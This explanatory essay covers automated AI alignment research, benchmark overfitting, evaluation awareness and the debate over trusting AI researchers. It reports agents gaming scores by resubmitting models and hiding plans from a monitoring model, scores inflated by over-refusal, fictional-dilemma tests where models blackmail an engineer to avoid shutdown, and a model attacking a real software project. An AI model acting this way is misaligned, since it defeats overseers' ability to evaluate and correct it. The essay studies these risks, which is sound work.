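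For two failures, the researchers audited methods from across the ranking as well as the winner. Lower scores are safer:

| Method's place in the benchmark ranking | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom (1st percentile) | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

For prompt injection, the winner closed 86% of the gap between the untrained model's score and the best possible score of 1, close to its 79% on the benchmarks. For deception, the winner closed only 28% of the gap, compared with 82% on the benchmarks. It also did no better than a method from the middle of the ranking, so the progress beyond that method seems to have raised the benchmark scores without making the model more honest in conversation.

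Eight audited methods are too few for firm conclusions. The percentages are also not strictly comparable, since the audit counts the worst moment of a conversation and the benchmarks count typical answers. But the 82% alone would not have revealed the difference.

### Optimizing a single benchmark

The agents' methods carried over to new tests much less when the researchers left them only one benchmark. One team working on prompt injection closed 70.9% of the gap on its single benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the same method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other, widening the gap by 11.9%.

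Three more teams worked on jailbreaks, each with a different benchmark. A typical agent closed 69.3% of the gap in the first team, 24.2% in the second and 79.2% in the third. When the researchers ran each team's winner on tests it hadn't optimized for, the average change was close to zero.

Using several benchmarks helps because a trick that works on one will often fail on another. But some tricks, such as refusing more requests, work on all of them. In a separate experiment, 12 agents spent a week improving a 32-billion-parameter model on ten kinds of behavior at once, as scored with Petri. This time the researchers also rejected any model that refused more harmless requests than before. The best method they accepted scored 21.6 on a scale where 100 is perfect, and the best one they rejected scored 48.0. Of the 73 rejections, 69 involved refusing too much.

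Without that rule, the agents would have reported more than twice the improvement, and much of it would have come from making the model less helpful. The researchers knew to add the rule because over-refusal is a familiar problem, but they could not have added one for a side effect nobody had noticed.

### Comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the ten failures. Each person had up to eight hours to write a proposal, which the team then implemented. The proposals covered seven of the failures, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

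The researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing the results, while the agents tried about 150 methods per failure. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. Some of those ideas might have worked on a second attempt with different settings.

Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers 20%. These figures compare the agents' best methods, averaged over several runs, with the average human proposal. When Anthropic compares the best methods from each group, the agents lead by 20%. The best human idea for deception also shared the core of the agents' method, which was to train the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives without pressure.

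Taking the best of 150 attempts inflates the agents' scores, just as it can inflate the PGR. The benchmarks had about 200 questions each, so the measured score of a model whose true score is 80% will typically be off by about 3 points. Combining several benchmarks reduces this error, but luck could still account for part of a 20% lead.

Chen and colleagues see this as evidence for a division of labor rather than as a direct contest. People would choose the benchmarks, agents would search for promising methods, and people would refine what the agents find. They also started 30 new runs from a human idea, and these did about as well as 30 runs without one. Human ideas may still have mattered, since all the agents first read a survey of published research.

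### Attempts to cheat

A monitoring model read the agents' work and reasoning, and found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 attempts, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a higher score by luck. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, the agent built training data that imitated a benchmark's format while trying to hide this from the monitor. In eight, it tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the model that reviewed proposals. Some attempts fell into more than one group.

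Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its failure, and none became a method that the researchers reported. But the 2.4% rate includes only detected cheating. Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, confirmed the cases, so accepting these results means partly trusting one copy of a model to check another. Anthropic thinks the monitor caught most of the cheating because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its reasoning, but warns that future models might not.

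### A weaker model trains a stronger one

Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 agents train a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, the agents tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

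This comes closer to how developers might use such agents, but the evidence is weaker than for the small models. Petri provided the score the agents were optimizing, so it could no longer serve as an independent test. The released model's training also had to cover many things besides the ten failures in the audit. Nobody tested whether the improvement would survive the extensive further training done before a model's release.

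### Training on cases like the test

A high score can make a model harder to judge. Anthropic had earlier found that Claude models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several ways to train this behavior out of Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of their test cases.

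They first trained it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an AI resists the temptation, but the rate fell only to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the example responses also explained the ethical reasons for resisting, and to about 1% with roughly three times as much data. But training on such dilemmas did not reduce misbehavior on separate automated audits.

They then tried conversations in which the AI advises a user who faces a dilemma. The AI itself faces no temptation, so these conversations look very different from the test. About 3 million tokens of this material worked as well on the test as 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas, and the resulting model did better on the audit.

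According to Kutasov and colleagues, training a model on cases like those in a test is risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. If a model fails a test 22% of the time, developers can see that there is a problem. If they then train it on similar cases until it passes, the problem may remain but the test will no longer reveal it. Something similar happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had trained on test-like dilemmas. It almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

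A good score is much better evidence when the training looked nothing like the test. To judge the score, people need to know how the developers trained the model.

### Evaluation awareness

Unlike a cap set, a language model may recognize that it is being tested. This **evaluation awareness** matters if the model behaves differently as a result.

Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time when it takes a situation to be real, never misbehaves when it suspects a test, and suspects a test in 96% of test cases. Its measured rate of misbehavior will be 4% of 10%, or 0.4%. Running 100 times as many tests would make that estimate more precise but no closer to 10%. Held-out tests wouldn't solve this either, because a model can recognize a test it has never seen.

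The 96% in the example is a real figure, but the other numbers are invented. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and reported that in 96% of the episodes in one test, the model considered whether it was being evaluated (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). A model that considers this possibility may not believe it, and even if it does, it may not act differently.

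Other measurements, which use different definitions, suggest that models' awareness of being tested is increasing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Claude Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of Anthropic's main behavioral audits, most often in scenarios about resisting shutdown or working with great autonomy. Anthropic also examined Mythos 5.2's internal signals and found that awareness of a test seemed to influence a choice in 43% of audit conversations, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives little or no indication of how much the model's behavior changed, or in which direction.

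Some evidence suggests that evaluation awareness used to have only a small effect on alignment scores. While developing Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic removed a set of training data that was causing a lot of this awareness. Leike reports that the finished model was much less aware of being tested and much less misaligned. If awareness had been the main reason for good scores, removing the data should have made them worse. Leike's best guess is that awareness played a "pretty minor role" in the progress of Anthropic's models during 2025.

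This is reasonable evidence about Opus 4.5, though Anthropic was improving other parts of the training at the same time. In June 2026 Anthropic likewise reported "only modest behavioral effects" in Claude Sonnet 5, even though the model's internal signals were largely enough to tell tests from real use.

Researchers can also weaken the internal signals associated with a model's awareness of being tested and see whether it behaves worse. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on a report that Anthropic published in April 2026, describes such an experiment. The altered model cooperated more with people who wanted to misuse it, but its deception and power seeking changed little. So awareness seems to have improved some scores and not others. The method can suppress only signals that researchers have found, and a model may have other ways of recognizing a test.

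None of this settles the matter for Mythos 5.2, a later model that notices tests more often. It can also be hard to agree on what the evidence means. In July 2026 Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during an AISI security test, and newer models behaved better when researchers replayed the scenario. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. The scores alone can't show which explanation is right, since either one would lead to the same good behavior.

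The attack also shows that a model can make the opposite mistake and take a real situation for a test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behavior as important evidence of misalignment even when the model suspects a simulation.

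Good behavior is weaker evidence of alignment when the model detects signs of a test. A transcript of a model attacking someone proves that it will do so in at least one situation, much as a single counterexample refutes a claim about a network. If the model behaves well in a thousand transcripts, they show how it acts in those conversations, and people have to judge whether it would act the same way if it detected no signs of a test.

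## The dispute over relying on checkable alignment research

Some researchers hope that AI systems will eventually take over alignment research, including the parts that no test can score. They would start with work that a program can score and use the results to build an AI researcher that people can trust with the rest. The argument for this plan has three premises:

1. Important parts of alignment research have usable automatic scores.
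2. Methods that AI systems find by raising those scores also work outside the tests.
3. Such methods are enough to produce an AI researcher that people can trust with the parts that have no score.

Under the last premise, people would use checked results as a reason to trust later work that they can't check. The mathematical cases didn't require this kind of trust, because each new result gets its own check, even after a success like FunSearch's 512 points.

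### Leike's case for a human-level researcher

Jan Leike argues for a plan of this kind in *Alignment is not solved*. Leike was nervous in early 2025, when several new models behaved badly. Claude Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on coding tests, and OpenAI's o3 lied a lot. Later models did much better in automated audits, and fairly simple changes to training were often enough to improve them. Leike's colleague Evan Hubinger is less reassured. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Hubinger considers most current models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones.

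Leike lists five areas in which researchers can already measure progress:

| Area | Aim | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong generalization | Train a strong model with a weaker one's labels | PGR |
| Scalable oversight | Help people judge work that is too hard for them to judge alone | PGR |
| Unsupervised elicitation | Get a model to use what it knows without giving it correct answers | PGR |
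| Production alignment | Make released models behave well | Automated audits |
| Control | Limit the harm that a misaligned model could do | Automated attacks on the safeguards |

In other areas, Leike suggests writing a list of grading criteria, letting AI agents optimize for it, and revising the list until it is hard to cheat.

Leike's goal is a model that is as good as people at alignment research, and aligned enough that they trust it more than themselves to do the work well. He doesn't expect people to align a superintelligence themselves, which might be extremely difficult. Researchers could still understand the model's work, because it would be in their own field and at about their own level. If people can work out how to align a superintelligence, a model of equal ability should be able to as well.

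Much of the work in alignment research is already automated. Leike reports that Claude writes almost all of the research code and does most of the reading of test conversations. In an informal poll, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools.

Leike also concedes that alignment is still in "easy mode", because people can understand what today's models write. With a superhuman model, he says, alignment work would feel more like raising the score on a test "that you can't look at and don't fully trust". He adds that Anthropic spent much of 2025 on hard "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear criteria for a good answer, but made little progress, and he isn't sure why.

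Leike acknowledges that alignment research is itself a hard fuzzy task, but he thinks agents can get a long way on the measurable parts. He also thinks they could compensate for poor judgment about which ideas are worth pursuing by trying a great many ideas, keeping the interesting results, and repeating those experiments many times.

### How much of the work has a score

Researchers at Anthropic don't all agree on which alignment tasks are measurable. Leike counts scalable oversight as measurable, but Chen and colleagues give it as an example of a task that is hard to supervise, in contrast to the ten failures they studied. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the performance gap recovered (PGR) is an exact score, but on a substitute for the real task.

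Some critics doubt that AI's success on scored tasks is good evidence of how it will do in the rest of research. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, but they point out that most tests of this possibility use tasks in which success is easy to verify.

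Their main evidence is the study by Kirgis and colleagues, which Kapoor and Narayanan coauthored. Agents in the study did all the engineering for two research papers but reached poorly supported conclusions. The agents repeatedly sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that human experts later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. They also left more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

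Two papers graded at a single point in time can't show that the gap is growing, and newer models might do better. But the researchers saw nearly all of the same failures when they repeated one of the projects with a different model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and different software.

Wen and colleagues question how much judgment agents need. If good research taste just means choosing directions that turn out well, an agent that tries enough different directions may not need it. This is a good argument when every attempt gets a reliable score, as in their experiment, but it doesn't help with questions like those in the two papers, where someone has to decide what evidence would settle them.

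Another objection is that nobody can separate the scored parts of research from the parts that need judgment. A reader commenting on Leike's post argues that even writing code involves dozens of judgment calls, such as what to plot and which patterns to report. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, by Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the example of automated attacks on a model. An agent has to decide which behaviors to look for, how to build the test environment and how to interpret what the model does, and people can't double-check every choice.

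Leike says that decisions based on taste take up only a small fraction of the time researchers spend on alignment. But time is a poor measure of how much these decisions matter, because a researcher can choose the wrong dataset in a minute and make a month of careful work worthless.

A better reply is that a final score makes many intermediate choices harmless. If an agent trains a model to resist jailbreaks, its confusing code and odd plots don't change how well the model scores on a held-out test. The objection is much stronger when the agent's product is a conclusion, such as "this model shows no sign of deception", because a bad choice at any step could have produced it.

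### Whether a higher score means better alignment

The evidence for the second premise is mixed. The methods from the April experiment worked on some new tasks but gave no clear improvement on a production model. The methods from August improved scores on all ten held-out benchmarks, but the gain on audits for deception was much smaller.

One of Leike's examples has become less convincing. Leike reports that misbehavior in Anthropic's fictional dilemmas fell to essentially zero with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and stayed there. Kutasov and colleagues later found that this model, which had trained on similar dilemmas, behaved much worse than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Cotra (2026) argues more generally in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outsiders can hardly tell whether a company has simply trained its models to do well on alignment benchmarks.

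The same problem could arise when we train AI agents to do research. Suppose we want an agent to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. We can't easily score its designs, so we train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it will learn what makes models lie. Bowkis and colleagues object that this training can be no better than the tests. If all the existing tests miss a certain kind of lie, an agent could predict every result without having learned anything about that kind of lie.

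Supporters can reply that researchers needn't rely on one test. The August experiment combined several benchmarks with a held-out benchmark and audits. Using several tests works well against the quirks of individual tests, but not against a mistake they all share. For example, people who don't know about a kind of lie are likely to leave it out of every test.

People also still choose the tests. Wen and colleagues expect that the main bottleneck in alignment research will become designing tests that agents can optimize without overfitting. Bowkis and colleagues warn that if this work is automated too, an agent's own measure is more likely to contain flaws that people miss, and all later research optimized for that measure would inherit them.

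### From scored problems to unscored ones

Wen and colleagues say that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would let researchers move from problems whose results can be scored to problems whose results nobody can score. People would be the weak teachers, and a more capable AI system would be the student. If the student reliably learned what its teachers meant instead of copying their mistakes, people could train it to do research that they couldn't grade accurately.

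Whether a method is general matters a lot, because people couldn't see it fail on questions that nobody can answer. The researchers tried two methods on other tasks, and one of them failed on code.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could fail even if no AI system tries to sabotage it. Their outline, which draws on proposals by Leike, Joshua Clymer and Joe Carlsmith, involves a series of AI agents, each of which helps researchers study the next, more capable one. At each stage, the researchers must estimate the probability that the next agent is secretly pursuing its own goals. If the estimate is low enough, they deploy that agent and use it to study its successor.

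The estimate depends on judgments that people often get wrong, such as how far the results of an experiment on a small model apply to a large one. Physicists in the 19th century widely believed, without good evidence, that light waves traveled through a substance called the ether, until later experiments and theories corrected them. Alignment researchers may not be able to correct a mistake in time, because they might discover it only after deploying a dangerous system.

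Human researchers make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues think that those of AI systems will be harder to find. One reason is that developers train AI systems on human approval, which removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the others. Suppose an AI system's papers contain 90 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors but only 10% of the subtle ones. Suppose also that training removes errors at the same rates:

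| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Errors reviewers catch | Errors they miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90 | 10 | 82 | 18 |
| After training | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The papers are now much better, and reviewers miss 9 errors instead of 18. But they catch a smaller share of the errors, 50% instead of 82%, so a clean review is weaker evidence that a paper's remaining flaws are minor. If the system also writes ten times as many papers, reviewers miss 90 errors. The pressure toward subtle errors is most dangerous when the number of papers also rises sharply, or when training also creates new errors that look convincing.

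AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file `scheming_test.py` and so reveal to the model that it is being tested.

Chen and colleagues reply that their work avoids the danger because an objective benchmark, rather than a fallible person, determines whether a fix works. This is a fair defense of automating the kind of work they studied, but it doesn't support the third premise, which is about work without such a benchmark.

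### Copies that make the same mistakes

Scientists correct one another partly because they make different mistakes. The comment on Leike's post argues that this correction could fail if copies of one model, or a few closely related models, do most of the research. Repeating the interesting experiments many times, as Leike suggests, would then give false confidence. If three independent reviewers each have a 20% chance of missing an error, the chance that all three miss it is 0.8%, but it stays at 20% if the reviewers are copies that miss the same errors.

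The same problem arises when people combine many results into one judgment. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about 1 in 10 million. But if there is a 5% chance that all ten rely on the same false assumption, the chance that they are all wrong is at least 5%. Bowkis and colleagues point out that this can happen even if the uncertainty stated in each paper is correct.

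Using models from different companies should help if they make different mistakes. Lean's alternative kernel nanoda lacked the official kernel's serious bug, but another alternative, lean4lean, shared it. Language models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they may share mistakes too. The repeat run with GPT-5.6 Sol also suggests this, though it was only one run.

Human researchers also share assumptions and fashions, so AI research should be compared with human science as it is actually practiced. The objection also matters little where results can be checked reliably. Even if a thousand copies of a model shared the same false belief about cap sets, a program would still reject any set that contained a line.

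### Whether checking is easier than producing

Leike's plan relies on people being able to check the work of a human-level AI researcher. Wen and colleagues have some evidence that this is possible. Understanding and verifying their agents' methods took them far less time than inventing the methods would have.

Kirgis and colleagues found a similar difference. The original authors spent months on their research questions, while grading an agent's paper takes an expert days. Grading is much less work, but still too much if agents write thousands of papers. At two days each, 1,000 papers would take one expert about eight working years. Each agent in the August experiment cost roughly $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour, so careful human review could easily cost more than the research.

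Quicker reviews are unreliable. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if they had been reviewed again.

Checking work can also be harder than producing it. Hiding a flaw in a large program is easier than confirming that the program has none, for the same reason that producing one counterexample is easier than proving that none exists. Many claims about alignment are hard to check in this way, because they are claims that a model will never do something. The experience of Wen and colleagues is little evidence about such claims, because they were checking methods whose results had a score.

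Developers can make the work easier to check. In the August experiment, one AI monitor compared each agent's written description of its method with the code and rejected descriptions that left out an important detail. Wen and colleagues suggest training agents to produce work that people can follow, because they expect agents that optimize only for scores to end up with ideas that are hard to verify. Bowkis and colleagues worry that methods for aligning a superintelligence may depend on concepts that people can't understand. Leike focuses on human-level researchers to avoid this problem, but that can help only until those researchers have to explain how to align something smarter.

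Another approach is to break a hard judgment into easier ones. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue about a claim until a person has to judge only one disputed step. This should help if the steps are easier to judge than the whole. According to Bowkis and colleagues, existing versions include no method for combining uncertain answers that may share the same error. By their account, Carlsmith proposes learning enough about how training generalizes to predict an agent's behavior on tasks that nobody can score.

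Researchers can test some of these ideas now. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving non-experts questions that only experts can judge, and seeing whether they reach the right answer with an AI system's help. They also suggest having one team use an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team tries to find them. The results would show how well particular kinds of review work against today's agents, though stronger agents might hide errors better.

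### An overall judgment without a score

AI companies already have to make safety judgments that no score can settle. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe. To reach an overall rating, its section on misalignment claims, among other things, that the models are "unlikely" to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting most of a model's behavior is "very unlikely".

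Anthropic gives four reasons for that last claim: its experience with earlier models, its experience with training designed to produce misalignment, the particular training these models received, and the results of its alignment assessment. The conclusion "very unlikely" can't be calculated from these reasons, and they may share a weakness. One limitation Anthropic lists is that models may recognize tests more often than it believes, which could distort both the current assessment and the company's experience with earlier models.

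Anthropic's risk report rated the risk from misalignment as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report, notes that the previous rating was "very low". It also says Anthropic was less sure than before that the risk from automated AI research was low, partly because its best tests had saturated, meaning that models now score too close to the maximum for the tests to be very informative. A company that relies on a score may therefore have to rely on opinion instead as its models become more capable.

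In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), researchers at the independent evaluator METR, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low in July. But they thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because the safeguards or alignment training had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

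The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it made no redactions. The verdict is still informative because the reviewers accepted the company's conclusion while rejecting much of the company's support for it. Their own reason for accepting it will get weaker with each more capable model, even if alignment methods don't get any worse.

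Cotra argues that it is too early to talk about verifying such safety claims. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to escape human control, and companies' claims are too vague to confirm or refute. Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to publish far more of the evidence behind their conclusions. Readers would still have to trust the investigators not to lie, but they could judge for themselves what the evidence meant.

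This will be difficult while the evidence is commercially valuable. In November, METR published a separate assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which it had much greater access to the company's data. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping Anthropic's competitors. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders can't see it to judge which is right.
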